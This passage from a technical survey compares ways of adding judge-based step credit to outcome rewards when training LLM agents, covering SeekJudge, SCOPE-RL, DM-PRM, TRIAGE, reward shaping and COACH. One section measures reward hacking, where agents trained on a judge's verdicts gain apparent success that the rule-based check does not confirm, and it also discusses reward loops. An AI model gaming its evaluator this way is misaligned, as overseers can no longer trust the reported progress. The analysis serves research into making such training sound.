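DM-PRM's gains may also depend on the size of the agent. All of its results come from one 1.5-billion-parameter model, which fails most tasks at the start. A stronger agent produces fewer groups in which every rollout fails and wastes fewer steps, so step-level credit would have less to correct. With PROVER, the average relative gain over GRPO fell from 9.9% for a 2-billion-parameter agent to 7.1% for a 4-billion-parameter one. DM-PRM's gains might shrink in the same way, but its longest episodes had 50 steps, and the gains might grow again on longer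 tasks where even strong agents rarely succeed.

The judge is closed, and a training run stops if it can't reach it. Trying another judge should be easy, since *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Husain and Saha, 2026) lists competing products from Perplexity, Liquid, Cloudflare and OpenAI. Fan and colleagues trained only with Jev, so we can't tell from their results what decision models can do in general and what is specific to Jev.

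## Step classes averaged into the episode reward: SeekJudge and SCOPE-RL

DM-PRM adds each step's score to the advantage of that step alone. Another approach averages a judge's step verdicts over a rollout and adds the average to the rollout's reward. A rollout with better steps then gets a higher reward, but all of its steps still share one advantage. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests both approaches on agents that operate a desktop computer. *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) averages the step labels within each solution to a mathematics problem.

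### Reading a long series of screenshots

A computer-use agent looks at a screenshot, then clicks, types or scrolls. A judge that receives all the screenshots of a rollout together can overlook the one that matters. Wan and colleagues showed this with 123 rollouts in which a single screenshot could decide whether the agent had completed the task. They always gave the judge, called CUAJudge, that screenshot, and its F1 score fell from 68 to 61 as they added others from the same rollout. Adding noise images of the same size did not lower the score, so the problem seems to be the competing content rather than the length of the input.

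SeekJudge therefore divides the work into four roles, all filled by one 9-billion-parameter model:

- Condense compares the screenshots before and after each action and writes a few lines about what changed.
- Ground names the button or field that the agent clicked, because the raw action contains only coordinates.
- Seek reads the resulting text timeline. It either reaches a verdict or asks a question about one screenshot, for at most eight rounds.
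- Analyze looks at that screenshot and answers the question in text.

No role receives more than two images at once. For a rollout with 52 images, the largest request to the model is about 12,000 tokens, compared with 80,000 for CUAJudge. Condense and Ground can also run while the agent is still acting, which cut the training overhead from 18.3 to 7.9 seconds per round of interaction.

### Nine classes and their scores

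At the end, the judge puts each step into one of nine classes, and a fixed table turns the class into a score:

| Class | Meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | Completes a part of the task | +0.15 |
| Correct decision | Picks the right option where the choice takes knowledge of icons or the application | +0.10 |
| Error correction | Undoes an earlier wrong action | +0.05 |
| Neutral | Any other step on the right path | 0 |
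| Off path | A detour or part of a wrong strategy | −0.05 |
| Missed correction | Carries on despite a clear sign of a problem | −0.05 |
| Meaningless | Repeats an action whose result is already known | −0.05 |
| Wrong action | An error that a later step builds on or that spoils the final result | −0.15 |
| False claim | Declares an incomplete task complete | −0.15 |

The judge needs to see later steps to apply some of these definitions. A click on the wrong menu may be only a detour if the agent then closes the menu, but it is a wrong action if later steps depend on it.

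The judge also rates the whole rollout from 0 to 100 on several scales, such as how much of the task the agent completed and how strong the evidence of failure is. A small statistical model combines five of these ratings into an episode score $S^{\text{traj}}$.

### Adding the mean step score

By default, the reward for rollout $i$ with $N_i$ steps is

$$R_i=S_i^{\text{traj}}+\frac{w}{N_i}\sum_{k=1}^{N_i}S_{i,k}^{\text{step}},\qquad \hat A_{i,k}=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)} .$$

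The advantage is the same for every step $k$ in an episode. Wan and colleagues set the weight $w$ to 2 before training and tried no other value.

Suppose a ten-step rollout contains two milestones, one correct decision, one wrong action and six neutral steps. The step scores add up to 0.25, so the reward rises by $2\times0.025=0.05$. Without the wrong action, it would have risen by 0.08. The wrong action still gets the same training signal as the milestones, because the classes only help to rank whole rollouts. Averaging the scores instead of summing them keeps the agent from raising its reward just by taking more steps. Five extra neutral steps would shrink the bonus from 0.05 to 0.03.

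Wan and colleagues tested the mean term in Impress, a presentation program and one of the three parts of OSWorld they used. The agent was UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a model built for operating computers. OSWorld's own rule-based check measured success in every row:

| Reward in training | Training tasks | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Rule, pass or fail | 43.00 | 30.43 |
| SeekJudge, pass or fail | 21.08 | 35.94 |
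| SeekJudge, episode score | 24.25 | 33.62 |
| SeekJudge, episode score and mean step score | 30.06 | 38.84 |

The mean step score raised test success by 5.2 points, from 33.62 to 38.84. Repeated runs had a standard deviation of about 2.0 points, so the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2.8. The gain is a little under twice that, so it is promising but not conclusive. The full reward beat a plain pass-or-fail verdict from the same judge by only 2.9 points, which could easily be chance.

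### Giving each step its own score

In a variant called SeekJudge-step, every step keeps the shared reward and adds its own score:

$$R_{i,k}=R_i+w\,S_{i,k}^{\text{step}},\qquad \hat A_{i,k}=\frac{R_{i,k}-\operatorname{mean}(\mathcal R)}{\operatorname{std}(\mathcal R)} .$$

The set $\mathcal R$ contains the rewards of all steps in all eight rollouts of the group. Suppose two rollouts have a shared reward of 0.9 and six have 0.2, and all eight are equally long. If we ignore the small effect of the step scores on the group's mean and standard deviation, the advantages are:

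| Step | In a rollout with 0.9 | In a rollout with 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | +2.72 | +0.41 |
| Neutral | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Meaningless | +1.40 | −0.91 |
| Wrong action | +0.74 | −1.57 |

Under the default rule, every step would get the value in the neutral row. The variant reinforces milestones even in poor rollouts, but it didn't reliably improve the agents. The next table shows how many points test success changed when the variant replaced the default rule. "OS" means tasks in the operating system itself.

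| Agent | Chrome | Impress | OS | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | −1.7 | +1.5 | −10.0 | −3.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −4.9 | −4.6 | +10.3 | +0.3 |

Over all six comparisons, the average change is −1.6 points, with a standard error of about 1.2. This is no evidence of a benefit and only weak evidence of harm. The two ten-point changes look too large for noise of about 2 points per run, but that estimate comes from only three pairs of repeated runs. The OS domain also has only 12 test tasks, so a single task changes the score by 8.3 points.

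### Why per-step credit may have failed

Wan and colleagues don't explain the result and leave per-step credit to future work, so the explanations here are conjecture.

The judge may make too many mistakes about individual steps. Wan and colleagues measured its accuracy on CUAStepBench, their set of 278 rollouts from 177 applications in which people marked each of the 5,634 steps as correct or erroneous. Only about 500 steps are errors, so a judge that never reported an error would still be right about 91% of the time, which is why SeekJudge's *CUAStepBench Leaderboard* uses F1. SeekJudge's precision on error steps was 44.5% and its recall 33.1%. At those rates, it finds about 165 of the 500 errors and wrongly flags about 205 good steps.

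Averaging reduces the effect of such mistakes. If the judge wrongly labels one neutral step in a 15-step rollout as a wrong action, the default rule lowers the shared reward by 0.02. The variant lowers that step's own reward by a further 0.30, so the agent learns to avoid an action that wasn't wrong. These accuracy figures may understate the judge's accuracy in training, because Wan and colleagues chose rollouts whose outcome was hard to judge. The benchmark also doesn't test whether the judge recognises milestones, which earn the largest bonus.

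Another possible cause is that the variant scores very different kinds of step on one scale. Opening a menu usually counts as neutral, while the click that applies the right format counts as a milestone, even though the agent can't make that click without opening the menu. Fan and colleagues ran into a related problem in WebShop and solved it by comparing steps of the same kind.

The experiment was also small, with 12 to 24 training tasks per domain, and a weight that suits the average may have been too large for individual steps in the variant. In the ten-step example above, the mean term adds 0.05 to the reward, whereas the variant gives a single milestone an extra 0.30.

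A later experiment makes it less likely that the missing rule-based reward was to blame. In *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept OSWorld's rule-based outcome reward and added SeekJudge's step scores as per-step credit with a mixing weight of 0.5. They trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B on 75 tasks and tested it on 140 that included those 75. The agent succeeded on 31.4%, against 30.4% for GRPO with the outcome reward alone. Three evaluations of the same trained agent varied by more than five points, so the one-point difference isn't a clear gain. Both methods scored 6.2% on the 65 tasks outside the training set.

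Shang and colleagues did better with their own judge, which reached 34.5% overall and 9.2% on the new tasks, although the lead on new tasks amounts to only two tasks. Their judge divides a rollout into groups of consecutive steps that pursue the same subgoal. It scores each step and each group from 0 to 1, and the reward for a step is

$$r_t=r_t^{\text{step}}\big(0.1+0.9\,r^{\text{group}}\big).$$

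A well-executed step towards a useless subgoal therefore earns little. On CUAStepBench, this judge caught 57.0% of the errors, far more than SeekJudge, but its precision was 30.9%. If its lead in training is real, missed errors may be more harmful than false alarms, which would fit AREW's finding that false praise seems more harmful than false blame.

Shang and colleagues also examined 65 steps on which their judge's judgements differed from people's. In 27 cases the judge lacked knowledge of the application, such as which menu held a setting. In 15 it misread the screen or the result of an action. In one rollout, it treated an invoice dated 3/1/2024 as newer than a receipt dated 12/1/2024 and gave full marks for opening the wrong email. Both problems are smaller for a judge of text-based household tasks, which may partly explain why per-step credit has worked better in ALFWorld.

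### A judge in place of the rule

Unlike the other designs, SeekJudge by default also uses the judge instead of rules for the outcome reward. Wan and colleagues argue that rules for computer tasks are often wrong or out of date. They ran another AI judge on about 1,000 rollouts that already had rule-based verdicts and found 71 disagreements. A person who didn't know which verdict came from the judge sided with it in 48 of them.

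The ratings don't completely replace the rule, because Wan and colleagues used its verdicts as labels when they fitted the statistical model that turns ratings into an episode score. They fitted the model to about 1,000 rollouts from the untrained agents. With a version fitted without any of these agents' rollouts, test success in Impress was 36.5% instead of 38.8%, still above the 30.4% of the agent trained on the rule.

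Across both agents and all three domains, test success was 3.3 points higher after training on SeekJudge than after training on the rule, a difference of 2.9 standard errors. The rule did better on the training tasks.

Replacing the rule with a judge could lead to reward hacking. To measure this, Wan and colleagues applied both the judge and the rule to the same training rollouts and compared how much each pass rate rose over 75 updates. The figures are in points, averaged over the three domains, for Qwen3-VL-8B:

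| Judge used as reward | Rise according to the judge | Rise according to the rule | Unconfirmed rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.0 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 |

With CUAJudge, five-sixths of the apparent progress was unconfirmed. *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (Xue, Liao and colleagues, 2026) introduced CUAJudge, which lists a task's requirements, selects important screenshots, compares the first state with the last and gives a pass or a fail. Xue and colleagues found that it agreed with people 93% of the time. The two results come from different tests and are compatible, because a judge can be right about most ordinary rollouts and still have weaknesses that training leads an agent to exploit.

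OS-Themis, another judge built from several cooperating agents, had the smallest unconfirmed rise, but it was stricter than the rule throughout, and the agents trained with it improved little. Some of the unconfirmed rise may be real success that the rule failed to recognise.

The measurement covers only the verdict on the whole episode. Agents could also learn to produce steps that look like milestones, and nobody has measured whether SeekJudge's step scores encourage this.

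### SCOPE-RL: labels only after a correct answer

SCOPE-RL trains models on mathematics problems and uses a rule-based program to check the answers. A language model labels the steps only if the answer is correct. Each step is a piece of one written solution, not an agent's action followed by an observation.

Training has two stages. The first uses no judge and breaks hard problems into sub-questions with checkable answers. If fewer than half of a group's eight attempts succeed, the model is shown the sub-questions and tries again. It gets partial credit for each sub-question it answers correctly before its first mistake.

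The step labels come in the second stage, where GPT-4.1-mini divides each correct solution into steps and gives each step one of five labels:

| Label | Meaning | Penalty weight $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | Makes real progress towards the solution | – |
| Mechanical | Correct routine calculation | 0.05 |
| Redundant | Repeats something already established | 0.20 |
| Reversion | Needlessly abandons correct reasoning | 0.25 |
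| Error | Contains a mistake, despite the correct final answer | 0.40 |

The reward for the whole solution is

$$R=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the answer is wrong},\\[4pt] \displaystyle S_u\cdot\prod_k(1-\lambda_k r_k)\cdot\frac{1}{1+0.5\ln(N+1)} & \text{if it is right}.\end{cases}$$

$S_u$ is the share of useful steps, $r_k$ is the share with each of the other labels, and $N$ is the number of steps. Suppose a correct solution has 13 useful steps, four mechanical steps, two redundant steps and one error. Its reward is about $0.65\times0.95\times0.40\approx0.245$. Deleting the two redundant steps would raise the reward to 0.282, while turning the error into a correct mechanical step would raise it only to 0.249. The distinction between useful and other steps therefore affects the reward far more than the four separate penalties do.

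The labels can't override the answer check, since a wrong solution never earns more than a right one. But they can still cause training to discourage a correct solution. If six correct solutions earn 0.30, 0.28, 0.26, 0.24, 0.22 and 0.10 and two wrong ones earn 0, the mean is 0.175, so the correct solution that earned 0.10 gets a negative advantage. The labels also provide a training signal when every answer in a group is right, but not when every answer is wrong.

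As in SeekJudge's default rule, all steps of a solution share one advantage, including the redundant ones.

Liu and colleagues tested the method with Qwen3 models and two sets of training problems. The table gives average accuracy on four science and mathematics tests. The last column gives the change in solution length during the label stage.

| Set-up | Outcome reward only | After sub-questions | After step labels | Length |
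|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model, DAPO-Math | 55.8 | 65.9 | 66.4 | −16% |
| 8B model, Big-Math | 53.6 | 62.4 | 64.8 | −4% |
| 8B model, DAPO-Math, GSPO | 61.6 | 66.0 | 66.9 | −22% |
| 0.6B model, DAPO-Math | 26.1 | 30.4 | 32.1 | −16% |

Most of the accuracy gain comes from the sub-questions. The label stage added 0.5 to 2.4 points. All four changes are positive, so a small real improvement is plausible, but shorter solutions are the more dependable benefit.

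Liu and colleagues also tried replacing the labels with a single overall score from the same judge. Accuracy on the DAPO-Math set-up was 64.0% instead of 66.4%, and solutions were 25% longer. This resembles TRIAGE's result that labels worked better than scores. Removing the four penalties lowered accuracy to 60.9%, a surprisingly large drop for factors that change the reward by only a few percent. Both altered versions finished below their starting accuracy of 65.9%. Variation between training runs, which Liu and colleagues don't report, may explain part of these differences.

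The accuracy of the training labels is also unknown, because experts assessed only a Gemini model used for evaluation, not the GPT-4.1-mini that supplied the rewards. Two experts checked about 1,250 steps and agreed with the Gemini judge 88% of the time on whether a step was useful, almost as often as they agreed with each other (90%).

Rewarding tidy solutions may also reduce their variety. With 128 attempts at each of the 15 problems in the first AIME 2025 competition paper, the model solved 14 before the label stage and 12 after it. A model trained using GRPO with the outcome reward alone solved 13. After the label stage, the number solved fell from 14 to 13 on the second paper and did not change on the 30 problems from 2024.

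## How each way of combining the signals changes what is optimised

SeekJudge and SCOPE-RL put step labels into the reward, while TRIAGE, AREW and DM-PRM add step credit to the advantage. An agent trained with any of them can learn to maximise something other than its success rate, and how far its objective can differ from success rate depends on how the two signals are combined. Researchers have studied this problem longest for reward shaping, where a designer adds rewards for progress to the real reward.

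### Progress bonuses and the circling bicycle

In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for getting closer but didn't penalise it for moving away, so it learned to ride in small circles near the start, collecting reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of shaping to bonuses that lack a particular form. The safe form starts from a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number for each state, and rewards a move from $s$ to $s'$ with

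$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

For the bicycle, $\Phi$ could be minus the distance to the goal. Without discounting, the penalty for moving away then equals the reward for moving the same distance closer, so a lap adds no net reward.

The general proof adds up the bonuses over a rollout of $T$ steps. Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so all but the first and last cancel:

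$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is zero at the end of every episode, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and the agent can't influence it. The same sum from any later state $s$ gives

$$Q'(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\Phi(s),\qquad V'(s)=V(s)-\Phi(s),\qquad A'(s,a)=A(s,a).$$

The bonus lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action stays the best and the advantages don't change. This holds for any potential, however badly it reflects real progress. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other added reward may make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows enough about the environment to rule this out.

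A safe bonus can still speed up learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms, the bonus produces the same updates as using the potential as the initial $Q$-values. A good potential therefore gives the learner better starting estimates, and further experience can correct a bad one.

In GRPO, however, this kind of shaping has no effect if the bonuses are added to each rollout's total reward. All eight rollouts in a group start in the same state, so each total changes by the same $-\Phi(s_0)$, which disappears when GRPO subtracts the group mean. The bonuses could help only if each step's credit counted only the rewards from that step onwards. They can also change which policy is optimal if a rollout that hits the step limit keeps the potential of its last state, because the agent then gains by stopping in a promising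 state.

### Why most step credit adds a second objective

Step credit usually differs from safe shaping in two ways. The judge scores an action directly, so its scores needn't be differences between the potentials of two states. The credit also affects only its own step, so later steps can't cancel it out.

The second difference matters even if the scores come from a potential. Suppose a judge gives the results page a potential of 0.25, the right product's page 0.30 and the wrong product's page 0.45, because the wrong product looks attractive. With no discount, the wrong click gets a bonus of +0.20 and going back gets −0.20. These cancel if the credit for the click includes later bonuses. But if each step is credited only with its own bonus, training favours the wrong click (+0.20) over the right one (+0.05) and discourages the agent from going back.

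The current policy's true value function is one potential that avoids this problem. As the section on process reward models showed, adding the change in this value only scales up the outcome gradient (ignoring the division by the standard deviation). GiGPO is close to this case because both of its terms come from outcomes. The two terms can reward speed differently, since the step term discounts later success, but neither rewards behaviour that doesn't lead to success.

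A judge's score has no such link to the outcome. Fan and colleagues describe DM-PRM's added term as a policy gradient in which the step scores are the rewards and the discount is zero. In a state $s$, the two terms together move the policy in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\left[\frac{Q(s,a)}{\sigma}+w\,c(s,a)\right],$$

with $Q$ and the credit $c$ held fixed. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's outcomes. Training favours the action with the largest bracket, which may not be the action with the largest $Q$.

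A discount of zero protects against the kind of circling in the bicycle example. The agent gets no credit for accepting a bad step now to collect a bonus later, and the stretch away from the goal would score below average. But a loop can survive if every step in it scores well, as searching and going back did in DM-PRM's WebShop pilot. Besides changing the baseline, Fan and colleagues added a sentence to the judge's question saying that repeatedly searching or going back without opening a product doesn't count as progress. TRIAGE's regression label also covers repeats. In both methods, the judge's view of earlier steps helps prevent loops from being rewarded, as the minus sign does in safe shaping.

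### How much success a label can outweigh

The bracket also shows how the two signals trade off. If two actions in the same state differ in credit by $\Delta c$, the outcome term outweighs that difference only if their chances of success differ by more than $w\,\sigma\,\Delta c$.

For TRIAGE in ALFWorld and WebShop, label values differ by at most 1.5 and have a weight of 0.2. In a group with two successes out of eight, $\sigma$ is 0.433, so the labels can outweigh a difference of up to 13 percentage points in the chance of success. In the shopping example, the right click leads to success 30% of the time and the wrong one 20%, so a judge that consistently labelled the wrong click decisive and the right one a regression would train the agent to choose the wrong click.

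In the earlier ALFWorld example, DM-PRM gave a credit of +1.65 for visiting a new place and −0.05 for returning to an old one. With a weight of 1, that gap outweighs a 74-point difference in the chance of success. If an agent needed to return to a place it had already searched and the judge scored this like a typical return, the outcome could hardly correct the mistake. If the scores in the group have a standard deviation of 0.2, a difference of 0.05 in the judge's probabilities is enough to reverse the preference between two clicks whose chances of success differ by ten points.

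These figures apply only to groups with mixed outcomes. When all eight rollouts fail or all succeed, nothing offsets the step credit, so it has more total influence on tasks that the agent almost always fails or almost always solves.

### Are TRIAGE's labels a baseline?

A baseline that depends only on the history before an action leaves the expected gradient unchanged. *TRIAGE* argues that its labels do too, and calls them "admissible baselines" because they are functions of the actions and observations around a step.

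Those actions include the current one, so the argument fails. The proof in the first section takes the baseline out of the sum over actions, which is valid only if the baseline is the same for every action. The judge also sees up to five later steps. Even a judge that read only those steps would usually violate the condition, because the current action affects them.

In the shopping example, let $\theta$ be the log-odds of the right click, and suppose the agent clicks each item half the time. The expected gradient is then $0.5\times0.5$ times the difference between the two clicks' average advantages. In groups with two successes, the outcome advantage averages +0.115 for the right click and −0.115 for the wrong one, which contributes $0.25\times0.23\approx0.058$. If TRIAGE labels the right click as exploration and the wrong one as regression, the labels contribute another $0.25\times0.2=0.050$.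 A valid baseline would add nothing to the expected gradient. The labels nearly double the expected gradient towards the right click, and would nearly cancel it if they were swapped.

The paper's other argument concerns how accurately the combined advantage matches the true one. Let $\delta$ be the true advantage of a step minus its GRPO advantage. Adding $\lambda c$ changes the mean squared error by

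$$\lambda^2\,\mathbb{E}[c^2]-2\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[c\,\delta].$$

(The paper writes the last expectation as a covariance, which is the same only if $c$ or $\delta$ has mean zero.) The error shrinks if the labels track $\delta$ closely enough. According to the paper, this should happen because GRPO gives too much credit to regressions in successful rollouts and too much blame to exploration in failed ones.

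But GRPO also penalises regressions too much in failed rollouts. The wrong click's true advantage is −0.115 in these units, so $\delta$ is $-0.115-1.73\approx-1.85$ in the 20% of cases where the agent recovers and $-0.115+0.58\approx+0.46$ in the other 80%. The weighted average is zero because uniform credit is right on average. A penalty that is the same in both cases therefore can't reduce the mean squared error for this click, and slightly raises it from 0.85 to 0.86.

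The example is special in that the results page is exactly as promising as the start of the task. In general, for an action $a$ in state $s$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta\mid s,a]=-\frac{V(s)-V(s_0)}{\sigma},$$

which depends on the position and not on the action. The best correction for a label would therefore be negative if the label mostly occurs in promising positions. Decisive steps probably do, yet their constant is +1. A judge that guesses the outcome from later steps makes matters worse, since it tends to praise steps in successful rollouts, where GRPO's credit is already too high.

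TRIAGE's good results therefore need another explanation. A simple possibility is that the regression label makes the penalty easier to detect. It raises the average penalty on the wrong click from 0.115 to 0.215, while the random variation around the average stays at 0.92, so the agent needs about 3.5 times fewer clicks to distinguish the penalty from noise. The combined number is a slightly worse estimate of the advantage, but it indicates the sign more reliably if the judge is right. This also fits the finding that TRIAGE's judge harmed the agent's performance when it answered without reasoning, since a baseline should not make the agent worse on average.

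### Eight rollouts under each rule

The table shows each rule applied to the earlier group with two successes, where the outcome advantages are +1.73 and −0.58, before any normalisation over the batch. The last column is for a group in which all eight rollouts fail.

| Rule | Bad step in a success | Good step in a failure | Good step when all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0 |
| TRIAGE, weight 0.2 | +1.63 | −0.38 | +0.20 |
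| AREW, weight 0.4 | +1.33 | −0.38 | +0.20 |
| DM-PRM, weight 1 | +1.23 | +0.92 | +1.50 |
| DM-PRM, weight 0.3 | +1.58 | −0.13 | +0.45 |
| Multiplying by 0.5 | +0.87 | −0.29 | 0 |
| Averaging into the reward | +1.72 | −0.52 | +2.65 |

For TRIAGE, the bad step is a regression and the good step is decisive. For AREW, each rollout contains two good steps and one bad one. For DM-PRM, the credits are −0.5 and +1.5. The last row uses SeekJudge's step scores but replaces its judged episode score with an outcome of 0 or 1. Each rollout has ten steps, where the bad step is a meaningless repeat and the good step is a milestone. All other steps are neutral, and every step gets the value shown.

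TRIAGE doesn't change any signs here. With a weight of 1, DM-PRM raises the good step from −0.58 to +0.92, so training reinforces it even though the rollout failed. With the WebShop weight of 0.3, a step in a failed rollout would need a credit above 1.9 to be reinforced.

The sign of an advantage is weak evidence of what is being optimised. Subtracting the same constant from every advantage can change many signs without changing the expected gradient, because the gradient depends on the differences between actions in the same state. The sign does matter for a single update when the agent has tried only one action in a state and has nothing to compare it with.

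The +2.65 in the last row comes from dividing by the standard deviation. One milestone in ten steps adds 0.03 to the reward of a failed rollout. If the other seven rollouts have a reward of 0, that 0.03 is the only difference in the group, and the division scales it up so that all ten steps get as much credit as they would if the rollout were the group's only success. SeekJudge's real episode scores vary continuously, so exact ties are rare, but similar scores cause the same problem. DM-PRM prevents it by putting a floor on its standard deviation.

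TRIAGE's normalisation over the whole batch can have a similar effect. If no group in a batch has mixed outcomes, every advantage is $\lambda c$, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels $\lambda$. The labels then have their full effect however small $\lambda$ is.

### Multiplying the advantage

A positive multiplier like GEAR's never changes the sign of an advantage, so it can penalise one step of a failed rollout less than another but can't reward either. It has no effect when all rollouts fail.

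A stronger version is Ding, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *ProAS*. They build a graph of states and actions from known successful rollouts and add new ones as training goes on. A step is reasonable if the graph contains its transition. It is also advancing if it leads to a state in the graph that the rollout hasn't visited yet. In rollouts with a positive advantage, unreasonable steps get zero. In rollouts with a negative advantage, ProAS multiplies the advantage of step $t$ by

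$$\frac{D_t}{\bar D},\qquad D_t=\text{number of non-advancing steps from } t \text{ to the end},$$

where $\bar D$ is the average of $D_t$ over the rollout. The total blame stays the same, but earlier steps get more of it.

This can penalise a good step more than GRPO does. In a failed five-step rollout where only the first and third steps advance, $D_t$ is 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1. The advantages are −0.79, −0.79, −0.52, −0.52 and −0.26, so the useful first step is penalised three times as much as the useless last one. To support the rule, Ding and colleagues took one failed ALFWorld rollout, forbade the original action at different points and sampled 50 continuations from each. Success was 24% where 47 non-advancing steps remained and 0% where four remained, but earlier points also leave the agent more time to recover. In full training runs, counting all remaining steps instead of only the non-advancing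 ones gave 81.5% success, against 87.0% for ProAS, so counting only non-advancing steps seems to help beyond the effect of position.

A step's average credit can have the wrong sign even if the rule preserves the sign in each rollout. Suppose the graph lacks the right click in the shopping example. With a multiplier of 1, the click gets 0 in the 30% of cases where it leads to success and −0.58 in the other 70%, so it averages −0.40 although its true advantage is positive. Adding successful routes to the graph should limit this mistake, and freezing the graph did lower ALFWorld success to 82.8%. Bad marks can ruin training even under a rule that never makes a negative advantage positive. When Ding and colleagues replaced the marks with random ones, success fell to about 48%, well below GRPO's 70.3%.

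The same study tested the progress marks as an additional step reward. This gave about 73% in ALFWorld and 61.2% in WebShop, compared with 87.0% and 64.6% for ProAS. The ALFWorld gap is large relative to the standard deviations over three runs, which were mostly two to three points. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying rather than adding, because the reward version also lacks the separate rules for successful and failed rollouts.

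### What keeping the outcome reward guarantees

Several papers describe their step credit as preserving the outcome reward or the goal it represents. This is true of one term in the formula, but what is optimised also depends on the other terms.

Zou and colleagues call AREW's correction a reward-preserving reallocation of credit. The corrections sum to zero within a rollout, but they apply to steps taken in different states. So adding 0.2 to a good question at the second turn and subtracting 0.2 from a bad one at the fifth changes what the agent does at both turns.

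*Beyond Trajectory Rewards* (2026) trains search agents with added step credit, normalised within each rollout. The paper concludes that this preserves the objective of giving correct answers. The correctness term remains, but the step term can still favour a less successful action, as in the bracket above. Normalising within a rollout also gives the best step of a very poor rollout about as much extra credit as the best step of an excellent one.

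*Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) extends GiGPO by giving extra credit to steps in failed rollouts that reach a new position in a reference. The credit is added only to GiGPO's step term, and the episode advantage still comes from the real outcome, so according to the paper the method can't promote a failure to a success. The rollout is still labelled a failure, but if its episode advantage is −0.58, any step with a step advantage above 0.58 gets a positive total advantage.

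Averaging the step scores into the reward gives a firmer guarantee about how single rollouts rank. Wan and colleagues chose scores and a weight that keep the bonus between −0.30 and +0.30. If the outcome were 0 or 1, every success would rank above every failure, but SeekJudge's episode score is continuous, so a large enough difference in bonus can reverse the order of two rollouts.

Even if the combined reward ranks every successful rollout above every failed one, the policy that succeeds most often may not have the highest expected reward. Suppose the average step score has a weight of 2. A policy that succeeds 80% of the time with an average step score of 0 has an expected reward of 0.80. A second policy that succeeds 75% of the time with an average step score of 0.05 has an expected reward of $0.75+2\times0.05=0.85$, so training pushes towards the second policy.

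The same is true of SCOPE-RL, which gives wrong answers a reward of zero. A policy that is right 80% of the time and averages 0.25 per correct solution would earn 0.20 overall. One that is right only 70% of the time but averages 0.30 per correct solution, because its solutions are tidier, would earn 0.21. Liu and colleagues train on sub-questions first because the step labels provide little signal until the model often reaches correct answers. The model is therefore also fairly accurate before tidiness starts to affect its reward.

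Only potential-based shaping, with the shaping rewards summed over all later steps, guarantees that the most successful policy stays optimal. The other rules can work well in practice, but the risk that they make a less successful policy optimal depends on how often the judge gives the higher rating to an action that lowers the chance of success.

### Is a verdict a reward or an advantage?

Researchers training robots and simple agents with human feedback faced the same choice long before language-model agents existed. A trainer who presses "good" could be giving the agent a reward to accumulate or judging the action it just took.

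TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, learns to predict the trainer's feedback for each action in each state, then chooses the action with the highest prediction. It treats feedback as a reward but looks only one step ahead, so it doesn't plan ways to collect more praise. Looking further ahead is risky because the agent can learn to repeat a loop that earns praise. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) reports that these loops, called positive reward cycles, often appeared in earlier studies that treated human feedback as an ordinary reward.

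TAMER assumes that an action deserves the same feedback whatever the agent usually does. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this with online participants who trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing forbidden cells. They rated every step on a scale from −50 to 50. In the third and last episode, every dog took the same route, which was safe but longer than necessary. Only its earlier behaviour differed:

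| Behaviour in the first two episodes | Mean rating of the last episode's first step |
|---|---|
| Crossed the forbidden cells | +9.8 |
| Took the same safe detour | −18.3 |
| Took the best route | −10.8 |

People praised a step when it improved on what the dog had done before and criticised it otherwise. In this respect, the ratings resemble advantages.

MacGlashan and colleagues therefore proposed COACH, which puts the feedback $f$ where a policy gradient has the advantage:

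$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\, f\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s),$$

with $\alpha$ as the learning rate. If $f$ equals the advantage of the current policy, the method converges to a local optimum of the expected reward. A later version for deep networks, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), uses only −1, 0 and 1. DM-PRM and TRIAGE add much the same kind of term to an outcome advantage. MacGlashan and colleagues had suggested combining COACH with rewards from the environment, but they didn't test it.

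The COACH paper compared COACH with TAMER on a small wheeled robot. One goal was to stay still when a ball was in view and drive forward when only a cylinder was. The trainer gave TAMER many quick rewards for staying near the ball, then taught it to drive towards the cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed. One more reward for staying then made it drive off, because a single reward was less than the large total TAMER had learned to predict. In COACH, any praise makes an action more likely. COACH learned all five behaviours, each in under two minutes, while TAMER failed on the two that the trainer built up from simpler ones. The trainer was one of the paper's authors, so this is more a demonstration than a controlled comparison.

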